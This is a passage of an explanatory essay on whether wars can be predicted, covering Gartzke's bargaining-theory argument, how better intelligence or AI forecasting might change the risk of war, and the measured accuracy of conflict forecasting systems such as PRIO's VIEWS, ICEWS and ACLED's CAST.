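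Real forecasters would fall short of these ceilings because they cannot look up what a war might cost a foreign government, but they can observe other useful things. Gleditsch argues that whether two governments already in a dispute will reach a deal may be unpredictable, but that which pairs get into dangerous disputes follows regular patterns. Quarrels over territory, for example, tend to recur, but formal agreements can often settle them for good. Disputes that spill over from a civil war are harder to settle, since any agreement depends partly on rebels whom neither government controls. Even so, *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future*, a 2013 paper by Gleditsch and Michael Ward, reports that researchers had generally found the predictions of existing statistical models of international conflict disappointing.

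Chen and colleagues call the problem that Gartzke raised "strategic indeterminacy." They argue that it is one of several barriers that make many variables perform poorly as immediate causes of escalation.

### Can the crisis record test the theory?

Rao's count of crises since 1945 is hard to compare with Gartzke's "about half" because Gartzke does not say how much fighting makes a war. Of the crises Rao counts, 17% reached full-scale war, and about 42% reached either full-scale war or serious clashes.

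His estimate applies only to crises in which both states are able and willing to fight, at least one is unsure of the other, and bluffing pays. A list of crises also includes many that one side never meant to escalate. If a third of all crises met his conditions and half of those ended in war, the overall rate would be 17%. The corrected formula also gives 17% if every crisis meets the conditions and B's maximum cost of war is about $30. Coletta and Gartzke conclude that researchers who do not know each side's costs of war "will not know which probability of war verifies the model".

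A better test is whether crises end in war more often when A's costs are low, as the formula predicts. Coletta and Gartzke doubt that this would be easy to test either. Suppose that democracies find war unusually costly. Under the formula, their demands should lead to war less often, but only if the states they confront have the same range of costs as other states' opponents. Democracies may confront a different sort of rival, which could cancel out the effect of their own higher costs.

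Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, suggests testing this indirectly by tracking forecast accuracy over time. If forecasts fail because of weak models, poor data or wrong assumptions, accuracy should improve gradually as researchers fix these problems. A long plateau despite much better data would point towards a limit on how predictable war is, though it could also mean that everyone was collecting the wrong data.

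Other scholars don't accept the limit as a reason to give up on forecasting. Schneider, Gleditsch and Carey (2010), in *Exploring the Past, Anticipating the Future*, criticise a school of thought that considers prediction impossible, and they point to models that make credible claims to forecast wars between states. They compare their field with seismology, which has not been abandoned even though it often fails to give warning of the worst earthquakes. The corrected proof fits that comparison better than a comparison with a coin toss, because seismologists know which regions are dangerous without knowing the day of the next earthquake.

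### Wars that need no secret

The proof covers only wars that arise from hidden information. A commitment problem can cause a war between two states that know everything about each other, as in the earlier example of a declining state that attacks a rising one while it still can. Nothing in that example is random, so a forecaster who could measure the costs of war and the changing odds of winning would know whether war was coming.

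Gartzke responds by considering how such wars end. If a declining state cripples its rival, the rival then has reason to fear the winner's future demands, so the same problem should keep the two fighting. Since most wars do end in a settlement, the settlement must somehow solve the problem. Two governments that could foresee it would agree to it before the last battle, and by the same logic before the battle preceding that one, and so on back to the start, "like a series of nested Russian dolls". If they cannot foresee it, uncertainty is again the cause of the war and the ordinary argument applies. If no settlement exists, the war must continue until one side can no longer fight, and Gartzke expects states to avoid anything so destructive in all but extreme cases.

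The weak step is the assumption that governments can agree before a war to the terms they would accept after it. War changes what each side can do. A rising state can break a promise not to demand more next year, but it cannot press for more if it has lost its army and factories. Even if both sides foresee the war's result, there may still be no one to enforce a settlement based on it.

Gartzke suggests, more practically, that the rising state could pay in advance with something it cannot take back, such as aid the other side spends at once. In the earlier example, the declining state expected $50 from attacking and at most $48 from waiting. A gift of $3 now would make waiting worth $51 and leave the rising state with $49 instead of the $10 it could expect from war. This works if the rising state has the money to spare, but a poor country whose only asset is a promising weapons programme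 may not.

How far Gartzke's conclusion holds therefore depends on how many wars begin this way. He admits that the share is unknown and that he is simply asserting that such wars are intense and relatively rare. Fearon had quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. If Taylor was right, the error-term argument applied least to the largest wars of that period.

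The distinction is less clear in practice. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva discusses Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war and its application to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the model, a new weapons programme takes time to change the military balance, so the stronger state has a window in which to attack. The risk depends partly on the stronger state's uncertainty about the programme. The danger created by a shift in power may be visible for years, but what triggers the attack still depends on what one government suspects, rightly or wrongly, about another.

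### Leaders who misjudge, and advisers who mislead

Gartzke's argument also depends on leaders' beliefs being right on average. He quotes a remark from Fearon's doctoral thesis that academics will predict better than leaders only if leaders have significant cognitive biases. The remark can also be read as advice to forecasters to look for such biases.

Suppose that A believes war could cost B anything up to $50, while the true limit is $30. A demands $65 and expects a 30% risk of war. B refuses whenever its cost is below $15, which happens half the time. An outsider who knows the true range will forecast a 50% risk and be more accurate than A's own government. If the true limit were $15, B would always refuse and the outsider could predict war with certainty. Slantchev and Tarar describe an extreme optimist who is convinced that he is superior and that his opponent doesn't see it. Nothing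 the opponent does will change his mind. When two such leaders confront each other, bargaining theory gives no reason to expect the outcome to be random.

The outsider has to recognise the bias before the crisis is over. Knowing that leaders are often overconfident is not enough for a useful forecast, which would also need evidence that this leader, or leaders in similar circumstances, had their demands refused more often than they expected. Gartzke would add that leaders who learned of such a record should correct themselves. It is reasonable to expect that of a professional poker player, but less reasonable to expect it of a head of government in a first crisis.

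Gartzke allows for another unusual kind of leader, one who enjoys risk so much that he prefers the gamble of war to any safe deal, such as Attila the Hun. But fighting does not reduce this appetite for risk, so Gartzke thinks that this explanation would imply either endless war or some outside change that made the leader bolder or more cautious, and that this change would then be the real cause.

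A government can also be wrong about its own strength. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021, an early draft) drops the assumption that each state knows how strong it is. In the model, the leader of state A depends on an intelligence agency that learns whether A's forces are strong, middling or useless, and that cares more about victory than the leader does. The agency reports truthfully when the forces are useless, because it does not want to lose. When they are strong or middling, it always reports that they are strong.

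To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose A and its rival are dividing $100 and war would cost each side $10. A would win 70% of the time if its forces were strong and 40% if they were middling. The rival knows which is true, and will accept a demand of up to $80 if the forces are strong or $50 if they are middling. A's leader has been told they are strong, but the two cases are equally likely. Demanding $80 is worth $55 on average, more than the $50 the leader could get safely. Half the time A's forces are middling and the rival fights, even though the leader was uncertain only about A's own forces.

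Davis concedes that a rival would seldom know a state better than its own leader does, but assumes this to isolate the effect. In the model, the missing fact that decides between war and peace is the state of A's army rather than a foreign leader's private resolve. A's own officers know that fact, and an audit might reveal it. Outsiders can also learn something from how a government is organised. Davis cites work by Jost on China, which argues that certain arrangements between leaders and the bureaucracy restrict information and lead to blunders. Knowing that a leader hears only from an eager agency would justify forecasting a higher probability of war, though not certainty.

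### An observer who has seen both hands

Gartzke concedes that researchers might be able to predict wars if they knew what governments were hiding. In early 1904, for example, an observer with sources in both capitals could have worked out that Russia and Japan had little or nothing to bargain over. Gleditsch mentions Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's work, which combines game theory with detailed information on actors' preferences and power to predict the outcomes of negotiations.

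Gartzke doubts that academics will often see what rival governments cannot. He also warns about judging resolve in hindsight, because a researcher who knows that a state fought will be tempted to call it resolute and then use that resolve to explain why it fought. A forecaster can avoid this by recording an estimate of each side's resolve before the outcome is known. Most historical datasets lack this safeguard because their coders knew how each crisis ended.

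Governments also try to keep observers ignorant. *AI prediction services and risks of war* cites a model by Meirowitz and Sartori in which states that start with no private information choose to create some, for example by arming unpredictably and in secret. A forecaster who learns to see through one form of concealment may face a different one by the next crisis.

When an observer learns the hidden fact, what they should predict depends on who else learns it. In the corrected example, an observer who discovers that war would cost B only $12 can predict with certainty that B will refuse A's demand of $65. But if the observer tells A, A can ask for $61 instead, and B will accept.

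## Would better machines reduce the uncertainty that leads to war?

The observer who tells A what B is hiding could be a machine that uses budgets, troop movements and intercepted messages to estimate how much a war would cost B. Suppose A has such a machine in the dispute where war would cost A $20 and could cost B anything up to $50. Without it, A demands $65 of the $100 and runs a 30% risk of war.

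The machine predicts only whether war would cost B more or less than $25, and it is always right. If the cost is more than $25, A demands $75, which B always accepts. If it is less, A's best demand is $52.50, which B refuses one time in ten. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall risk of war falls to 5%.

The machine's answers would predict war well if they went only to an outside forecaster. A would still demand $65, and B would refuse 60% of the time when war would cost it less than $25, and never when war would cost it more. Once A has the answers and adjusts its demands, B refuses 10% of the time in the first case and still never in the second. Most of the information that could have predicted war is instead reflected in the terms of the deal, as Gartzke's argument implies.

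A's average payoff rises by about $8, while B's falls by about $1. Some Bs gain, because A now knows not to demand too much from them. But a reluctant B, for whom war would cost more than $25, keeps $25 of the $100 instead of $35. If a reluctant B could make the machine misread it as resolute, it would keep $47.50, so it would pay up to $22.50 to deceive the machine. If every reluctant B managed this, the machine would classify every B as resolute, so its output would no longer help A, and A would go back to demanding $65.

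Even occasional errors remove much of the benefit. The table assumes that the machine misclassifies both kinds of B equally often and that A knows the error rate.

| How often the machine is right | A's demand if told B's cost is below $25 | A's demand if told it is above $25 | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | $65 | $65 | 30% |
| 60% | $60.83 | $71.25 | 30% |
| 80% | $55.63 | $75 | 19% |
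| 90% | $53.89 | $75 | 12% |
| 100% | $52.50 | $75 | 5% |

With a machine that is right 60% of the time, A asks less of opponents who look resolute and more of those who look reluctant. Asking less prevents exactly as many wars as asking more causes. A still gains about 50 cents on average, so it would want the machine even though peace is no more likely. In this example, the risk of war starts to fall only when accuracy passes about 64%. Other assumptions about B's costs would change that threshold.

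### The record of spy satellites

Reconnaissance satellites have already given governments a much better view of their rivals. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that American and Soviet satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that marked the early Cold War. Erik Gartzke, who made the error-term argument, and Bryan Early tested whether such satellites also made attacks less likely.

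Early and Gartzke describe the study in a 2021 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. They combined records of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010 with data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites. Countries with these satellites were significantly less likely to suffer an attack in a major dispute, even after the researchers accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

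Their explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks difficult, and that everyone knows it. If a spy finds a hole in a rival's defences, his government can't mention it in negotiations, because the rival would repair it, so the government is tempted to use the secret in an attack. A satellite keeps working after the rival learns about it, so its owner's advantage is no secret, and the rival can take it into account and make concessions. By this reasoning, a forecasting machine that works from public images should do more to keep the peace than one that depends on a tapped phone in the rival's cabinet office.

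The evidence has limits. The countries with spy satellites in those decades were mostly rich and well armed, and statistical controls may not fully account for that. The study measures how often a country was the target of a serious attack, not how often it went to war. High-quality commercial imagery was widely available for only about the last decade of the data.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a hard test of whether better information makes war less likely. A few weeks before it, Gartzke and Early wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that satellite images had forced Russia to acknowledge its build-up on the border. Vladimir Putin denied only that the troops were there to invade. Gartzke and Early added that satellites show what a government is doing but not why. They also thought Putin might hesitate because of how large a force Russia would need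 without surprise.

Satellite images of its troops did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) reports that, days into the war, Ukraine was asking commercial satellite companies for real-time images to help its forces fight. Gartzke and Early later argued that such images make aggression less useful, because Ukrainian soldiers already know where Russia is preparing to strike. One invasion does not overturn an average taken over sixty years, but it suggests that a state can accept the loss of surprise and attack anyway, and that images of its troops leave its rivals guessing about its intentions.

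### Keeping a rival guessing

A small state may have few ways to deceive a great power's machine, but two great powers would both have the resources to hide from each other's machines, and there are several theoretical reasons to expect that they would.

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008), the source of the secret-arming model mentioned earlier, shows that two states choosing how much to arm before they bargain will keep each other uncertain about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war. To see why, suppose A and B are bargaining over $100, war costs each side $20, and B can secretly spend $10 on weapons that raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Fighting is then worth $30 to an unarmed B and $60 to an armed one.

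If A expects B to arm, it will offer $60, and B can save $10 by not arming because it will get the $60 anyway. If A expects B not to arm, it will offer $30, and B can do better by arming and fighting. So neither side's choice can be predictable in a stable outcome. In the only stable outcome, B arms 43% of the time and A makes the low offer a third of the time. War breaks out whenever A makes the low offer to an armed B, which happens 14% of the time.

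A forecaster with a complete record of such disputes would learn these percentages but could not predict what B would do next. If a machine could reveal what was in B's arms depots, B would always arm, A would always offer $60, and there would be no war. The result depends on weapons being easier to hide than to find.

States may keep secrets even when they could prove their strength without any difficulty. David Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* begins with a case in which proof did prevent a battle. In September 1862, John Wilder, who commanded a Union garrison in Munfordville, Kentucky, refused to surrender to Confederate troops until he could see how many there were. A Confederate general took him along the lines, and Wilder counted the guns and surrendered.

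A secret plan of attack is harder to show, because the enemy can then prepare for it. Suppose B has a plan that would win 80% of the time if it came as a surprise and 40% of the time if A were ready for it. War again costs each side $20. If B reveals the plan, A will prepare, and fighting will be worth $20 to B and $40 to A. If they settle instead and split the $40 saved by not fighting equally, B gets $40. If B hides the plan and attacks, it can expect $60 if A is surprised and $20 if A is ready. B therefore does better to hide the plan and fight whenever it thinks the chance of surprise is above one half.

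Lindsey applies this reasoning to the Gulf War of 1991. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, and Iraq's leaders were counting on losses of several thousand to make the United States negotiate. The Americans instead planned to go round the Iraqi army through the western desert, where they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. They could easily have shown Iraq that the desert was passable and that satellite navigation worked there, but Iraq would then have moved its troops. The facts about the terrain and the equipment were openly available, so a better analyst in Baghdad might have worked out the danger, and a better forecast could have made a difference if Saddam Hussein had believed it.

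Weak states can gain from secrecy too. In 1756 France pretended to prepare an invasion of England, though it had no troop transports in its Channel ports. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and left Minorca poorly defended. France invaded the island, and Britain declared war as soon as the news reached London. So a state's willingness to fight doesn't prove that it is strong, and overestimating an enemy can lead to war, as underestimating one can. In Lindsey's model, both sides know the overall balance of forces and the costs of war, and only the plan is secret. War is most likely in the model when surprise is moderately valuable. If surprise has little value, states reveal their plans and settle. If it is very valuable, the other side makes a generous offer to avoid a surprise attack.

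### Leaving the outcome to chance

Sometimes a state has no secret for a machine to find, because it has deliberately left the outcome open. One reason to do this, according to Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, is to stop an enemy from anticipating a move, as when an air force sends out its planes at random times. Schelling points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that this works only if the enemy's spies cannot get at the method of choosing.

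Uncertainty can also make a threat believable. Schelling imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates and threatens to crash the car unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Nobody would believe that the driver will kill them both on purpose, but at high speed they might crash by accident. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells another of Schelling's illustrations, in which two quarrelling climbers are roped together at the edge of a crevasse.

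A threat can work even if the risk of war it creates is small. If a rival that stands firm gains $10 when war is avoided and loses $90 when war follows, it should back down once the chance of war exceeds 10%. Schelling advises keeping the risk no higher than necessary, because the threat may fail if the threatener has misjudged the rival or the rival has not received the message.

A machine that could foresee whether the car would skid would ruin the driver's threat, because the hitchhiker would know whether to ignore it. If the outcome depends on a patch of oil or a nervous sentry, the best available forecast may be only a probability, such as 10%. This assumes that leaders give up some control over the outcome. Reiter's evidence that they keep their commitments flexible suggests that they do so reluctantly. If so, more of the outcome depends on decisions that a well-placed observer could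 discover.

A mathematical result goes further because it doesn't require anyone to choose at random. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, start with matching pennies, a game where two players each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. A defender choosing which beach to guard and an invader choosing where to land face the same problem. In Foster and Young's version, the players win things like ice cream and crisps, and neither knows how much the other likes them.

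Suppose A studies B's past moves, expects tails, and plays tails to match it. If B is also good at predicting, it foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both players could predict well only if at least one were choosing at random. A rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it, and if the value of each prize could be any number in a range, the chance of an exact tie is zero.

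Foster and Young prove that in repeated games of pure conflict with slightly uncertain payoffs, at least one player will never learn to predict the other, even if the players plan ahead. Faster computers would not help, because the theorem covers every method of learning from past moves.

The theorem leaves room for forecasting in three ways. It assumes that the players learn only from each other's moves, so it does not cover a machine that reads intercepted orders. An outside observer may still find stable patterns in the players' average behaviour, such as how often each plays heads, even though the players cannot predict each other's next move. War is also not a game of pure conflict, because both sides gain from avoiding it, and for other kinds of game Foster and Young prove only that prediction can fail. The theorem therefore applies better to the choice of where to attack than to the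 choice between war and peace.

### When B has the machine

Besides helping A learn about B, a machine could help B learn about itself, since governments can misjudge their own armies and how many losses their voters would accept. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies a state that can spend resources to learn about itself in secret before bargaining starts. Its examples include Russia's Zapad military exercises in 1999 and the private efforts of American administrations to estimate the political damage of war before the 1991 and 2003 wars with Iraq.

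We can apply their formulas to the original dispute, in which war would cost B anything up to $50, but now B does not know its own cost. Fighting is worth $25 to B on average, so A demands $75 and B accepts. But this demand makes accepting and fighting equally good for B, which is when learning more about its cost is most valuable. B will pay to learn more if the price is low enough.

| What it costs B to learn | Chance that B learns | A's demand | Risk of war |
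|---|---|---|---|
| More than $6.25 | 0% | $75 | 0% |
| $6 | 72% | $74.49 | 36% |
| $4 | 83% | $70 | 33% |
| Less than $2.25 | 100% | $65 | 30% |

A tool that made self-assessment easier could therefore turn a dispute that was certain to end peacefully into one with a 36% risk of war. Making self-assessment even easier would lower the risk only a little. The risk is greatest when self-assessment is moderately difficult, because A makes harsh demands without knowing whether B has learned its own cost.

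The result depends on secrecy, because if A learned the same facts, it could adjust its demand and there would be no war. B's learning can also prevent war when B is very unsure of its own strength and the losses from war would be small. A then sometimes makes an offer so low that B would reject it if uninformed, but will accept it after discovering how weak it is.

### Four effects at once

Uncertainty is only one of the causes of war that AI could change. In *The More Dismal Science*, Jon Lindsay (2024) argues that AI could alter all four parts of the simplest bargaining model at the same time: military power, the costs of war, each side's demands, and uncertainty. He argues that these changes would not always make peace more likely.

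If AI visibly strengthens an army, rivals should make concessions rather than fight. But many plans for military AI rely on speed, stealth and surprise, and a state cannot use a capability as a threat if revealing it would let the rival counter it. The state then grows stronger without its rivals knowing, which makes miscalculation more likely.

AI could also lower the costs of war by replacing soldiers with machines. Lindsay reasons that if it does so for both sides, the bargaining range shrinks and war may become more attractive. In the $100 dispute, the effect depends on whose costs fall. Halving A's cost to $10 raises the risk of war from 30% to 40%, and the risk that remains with a one-question machine that is always right rises from 5% to 15%. Halving both sides' costs leaves the risk at 30%, because it also halves the range within which A has to guess B's cost.

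A state that fights with machines also reveals less about its resolve. Its enemy can't tell whether it uses them because they work or because it couldn't bear casualties of its own. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tended to attack civilians more often, which fits the idea that they were looking for a better test of their enemy's resolve.

States may also demand more, because AI gives them more to fight over. If military power depends on advanced chips, Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of them, becomes more important to the United States.

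Lindsay doubts that better automation produces better armies and that states bargain rationally, but he grants both for the sake of argument. Even then, he considers the overall effect impossible to determine, because governments will choose differently between power, low costs, influence and stability. Better forecasting could therefore reduce one cause of war while other uses of the same technology increase another.

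### Could machines prove what they know?

A more hopeful possibility is that advanced AI systems could show each other private information in a form the other side can check. Jesse Clifton examines this in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Two such systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves, which human leaders cannot do.

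Economists use an argument called unravelling to explain why the ability to prove things might be enough to remove uncertainty between states. If resolute states can prove their resolve, they will, and everyone will take silence as a sign of reluctance. The most resolute of the silent states then gain by proving their resolve too, and so on until every state's resolve is known.

This argument can fail in the $50 example. If B proves that war would cost it $10, A demands $60 and B keeps $40, which is what it could expect from fighting. Peace saves $30, but A takes all of it because A makes the only demand. Even a small reason for secrecy, such as a military plan worth protecting, would then keep B quiet. If the two sides split the savings equally, B would keep $55 and have a good reason to disclose its costs. Disclosure therefore depends on how the two sides divide the savings from peace as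 well as on the technology.

Unravelling can also fail when a state can prove only part of what it knows. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) finds that, under certain conditions, full disclosure can still happen if the party had to acquire its information rather than having it from the start.

Clifton proposes conditional disclosure to deal with the problem of military secrets. The copies could inspect one another and send back only the facts needed for a bargain, or one side could reveal its secrets after the other had committed not to exploit them. In theory, agents that can disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient agreement available.

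He gives several reasons they might fail to reach it. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could design successors transparent enough to inspect. A state that took the time to build a more transparent system might fall behind its rivals. A very complex society's willingness to fight might also depend on too many factors to summarise or check. Governments already present a similar problem, since ministers, generals and voters all affect how long a country will fight, and nobody can copy them for inspection.

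Disclosure also doesn't prevent states from making incompatible commitments. If A commits to taking at least $60 of the $100 before learning that B has committed to taking at least $50, they will fight even if each can read the other perfectly. Clifton warns that partial progress could make matters worse, because a state whose threats had become more credible might make more threats.

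## How accurate are the statistical systems that forecast armed conflict?

The bargaining examples used imaginary machines, with accuracy figures chosen to suit the arithmetic, but governments and universities have been building real forecasting systems since the 1990s. Most of these forecast civil conflict rather than war between states, partly because civil conflict is far more common, so there are more cases to train a model on.

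### The first systems

In 1994 the CIA set up what became the Political Instability Task Force, a group of university researchers who looked for signs that a country was heading for civil war, genocide or political collapse. Jack Goldstone and other members reported in 2010 that a simple model, using factors such as the type of government and infant mortality, could distinguish countries that would become unstable from those that would stay stable two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy. Most of its alarms would be false, because instability is rare. If 2 in 100 countries become unstable in a given year, and the model correctly classifies 80% of the unstable countries and 80% of the stable ones, only 7.5% of its alarms are correct.

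DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, then funded the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). Its software turned news reports into coded events, such as a protest or a threat, and several teams built forecasting models for the project. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, by Ward, Metternich and colleagues, describes how a Duke University team forecast conflict month by month, up to six months ahead, and reports few false alarms and few missed conflicts. But machine coding can make serious errors. In June 2019 ICEWS rated 25 events between the United States and Iran as about as severe as a nuclear war, although most were only hostile words.

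Ward and colleagues also tested one of the most cited explanations of civil war, published by James Fearon and David Laitin in 2003. They fitted its model to data up to 1999 and calculated each country's chance of a new civil war over the following ten years. The probability accumulated with each year a country stayed at peace, so Nigeria's rose from 15% in 2000 to 54% in 2004, when a war began there. Worldwide, 33 civil wars began in that decade.

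| Probability that triggers an alarm | Onsets caught, out of 33 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 3 | 26 | 10% |
| 10% | 15 | 256 | 6% |
| 5% | 21 | 508 | 4% |

Fearon and Laitin's model had an AUC of only 0.65. A civil war began in about 2.5% of the country-years, so a country flagged at the 10% threshold was only about twice as likely as the average country to see one. Fearon and Laitin wanted to explain civil wars, not to forecast them, and many of their variables are statistically significant. The test shows that a statistically significant variable can still be of little help in predicting where the next war will start.

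### Forecasts published in 2011

In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published the probability of conflict in every country for every year up to 2050. Their model used poverty, education, population, ethnic composition and the history of conflict in each country and its neighbours. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* reports an AUC of 0.937 when the model was tested on 2007–2009, seven to nine years after its data ended. When a probability above 30% was counted as a prediction of conflict, the model correctly predicted 79% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of peaceful cases.

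*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the published forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018. At the same 30% threshold, the model correctly predicted nearly 70% of wars, with a false positive rate of 3.5%. At a 50% threshold, it correctly predicted 30%, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. The live forecasts missed more wars than those in the earlier test but raised fewer false alarms, so they were more cautious but not clearly worse.

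These results look far better than the ones Ward and colleagues found, mainly because the PRIO model also got credit for forecasting that existing wars would continue, while Ward and colleagues counted only new ones. The PRIO model correctly forecast a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka, but missed the wars that broke out in Libya and Syria in 2011.

Nygård and colleagues say that the model was good at identifying which countries would have a war at some point but much worse at predicting when. This is almost inevitable because the model's inputs include a country's poverty, education and ethnic make-up, which are nearly the same in the year before a war as in the year it starts.

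### How VIEWS works

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a joint project of PRIO and Uppsala University, has published monthly forecasts since 2018.

1. The researchers divide the world into countries and, for Africa and the Middle East, also into squares of half a degree, about 55 km across at the equator. They make a separate forecast for each unit and each month.
2. For every unit they collect data on past violence, the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which relies heavily on news reports.
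3. They train many machine-learning models on these data and combine them into one forecast, called an ensemble. Combining helps because the errors of different models partly cancel out.
4. The ensemble produces forecasts for each of the next 36 months.

VIEWS originally gave only the probability that a conflict would occur. Hegre (2020) compared the forecasts published from July 2018 to December 2019 with earlier tests on 2015–17 and judged that the system was performing well. The same update forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It also showed some signs of lower risk in Mozambique, where insurgents captured a northern port in August 2020.

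*Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) describes the switch from forecasting whether there will be conflict to forecasting how many people it will kill. PRIO (2025) published the model's forecasts for 2026, which put Ukraine first with 28,300 battle deaths, followed by Palestine/Israel with 7,700 and Sudan with 4,300. UCDP had already recorded 59,600 deaths in Ukraine in 2025. The forecast is lower partly because it averages over possible futures, including one in which the war ends. If a war has an even chance of stopping in January and would otherwise kill 60,000 people, the expected toll is 30,000, a figure that matches neither outcome.

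PRIO notes that VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. The deadliest wars often last several years, so judging that record requires knowing how many countries a list copied from the previous year would have got right.

The best-known rival system is the Conflict Alert System (CAST), run by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world. CAST forecasts the number of violent events, such as battles and attacks on civilians, up to six months ahead, and shows users which variables drive each forecast. The choice of data greatly affects how accurate a forecast appears. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP recorded 28, because ACLED includes killings by unnamed armed groups.

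### Scoring a forecast of deaths

An expected toll of 10 deaths next month could mean that about 10 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and otherwise none. Governments would prepare differently for the two. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, therefore asked forecasters for a probability distribution, which gives the chance of every possible toll.

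They scored the entries mainly with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbb{1}\{x \ge y\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the toll will be $x$ or lower, $y$ is the actual toll, and the last term is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the actual toll.

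Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasters using a score where lower is better. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, and the second gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, the more confident first forecaster does much better, scoring 0.1² × 101, or about 1, while the second scores 0.5² × 120 = 30. If 101 people die, the first does much worse, scoring about 82, while the second still scores 30.

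A forecasting system's score means little without a simple benchmark to compare it with. Hegre and colleagues scored several such benchmarks for all countries from 2018 to 2023, using data that ended two months before each year began.

| Simple forecast | Average CRPS, 2018–2023 | CRPS in 2022 | CRPS in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| The last recorded month continues, with some random variation | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
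| Each of the country's last 12 monthly tolls is equally likely | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Random draws from 20 years of tolls in all countries | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

The forecast that repeated the last month's death toll did very badly in 2023, probably because it was still projecting Ethiopia's deaths from October 2022. The Ethiopian government and the Tigrayan forces agreed to stop fighting in early November. The forecast based on the last 12 months, which the organisers call "Conflictology", was the best on average, beating the forecast of no deaths by 13%. But in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, even Conflictology did slightly worse than the forecast of no deaths.

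### Two competitions

VIEWS held its first prediction competition in 2020. Entrants had to forecast, in advance, changes in the number of deaths in African countries and grid squares from October 2020 to March 2021. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, report that an ensemble of all the entries was significantly better than the average entry, and that models could beat a baseline.

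The 2025 article by Hegre and colleagues gives a less favorable account of the same competition. On common measures, a model that always predicted no change beat most, but not all, of the entries. The two accounts can both be true, since a few good models are enough to show that the baseline is beatable. A government choosing a model in advance would still have been more likely to pick one that did worse than the baseline.

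For the second competition, 13 teams submitted 24 models, ranging from simple statistical formulas to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The models used data through April 2024 to forecast the months from July 2024 to June 2025. In an interim ranking in February 2025, PRIO put Conflictology ahead of every entry for both countries and grid squares. At the country level, the next best were a model that tracks how countries move between peace and conflict and a Bayesian statistical model.

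The organisers added Conflictology on the advice of the scoring committee after the competition had started, so beating it was not part of the original task. One team, Drauz and Becker, had already built its entry on the same idea. At the grid level, the tree-based models by Mittermaier and colleagues came closest to beating Conflictology. Mittermaier and colleagues reported in March 2026 that VIEWS had since ranked these models first among all the contributions, but that ranking does not establish whether they also overtook Conflictology.

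### Do richer models add anything?

Autoregressive models predict future violence from recent violence alone. In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) find that these models match or beat more complex ones across several countries and set-ups. Adding data on a country's economy or institutions often helps little and sometimes makes forecasts worse. Chadefaux and Schincariol argue that violence leads to more violence, in bursts, as fighters react to one another, and that social conditions change too slowly to explain when those bursts occur.

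*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* argues that past deaths are so useful partly because they reflect things that nobody measures locally, such as a ceasefire breaking down or a local government losing control. Its neural network, HydraNet, takes only past deaths as input. It treats monthly maps of violence like frames of a film and learns to predict the next ones.

In a test on 2016–2018, HydraNet had an average precision of 0.304 for conflicts involving a state, compared with 0.272 for the best VIEWS ensemble and 0.13 for a no-change forecast. Average precision summarises the precision–recall curve, and random guessing would score about 0.005. HydraNet's lead on this measure is not surprising, because it was designed mainly for average precision. VIEWS had the better AUC, at 0.921 against 0.907. The comparison also used past data, so it is weaker evidence than a live test would be.

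*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) uses forecasts that VIEWS had published. It adapts a program called ShapeFinder, which takes the pattern of deaths across a conflict zone over the past 12 months and searches records since 1989 for similar ones. The program then groups the outcomes of those earlier cases and forecasts the average of the largest group.

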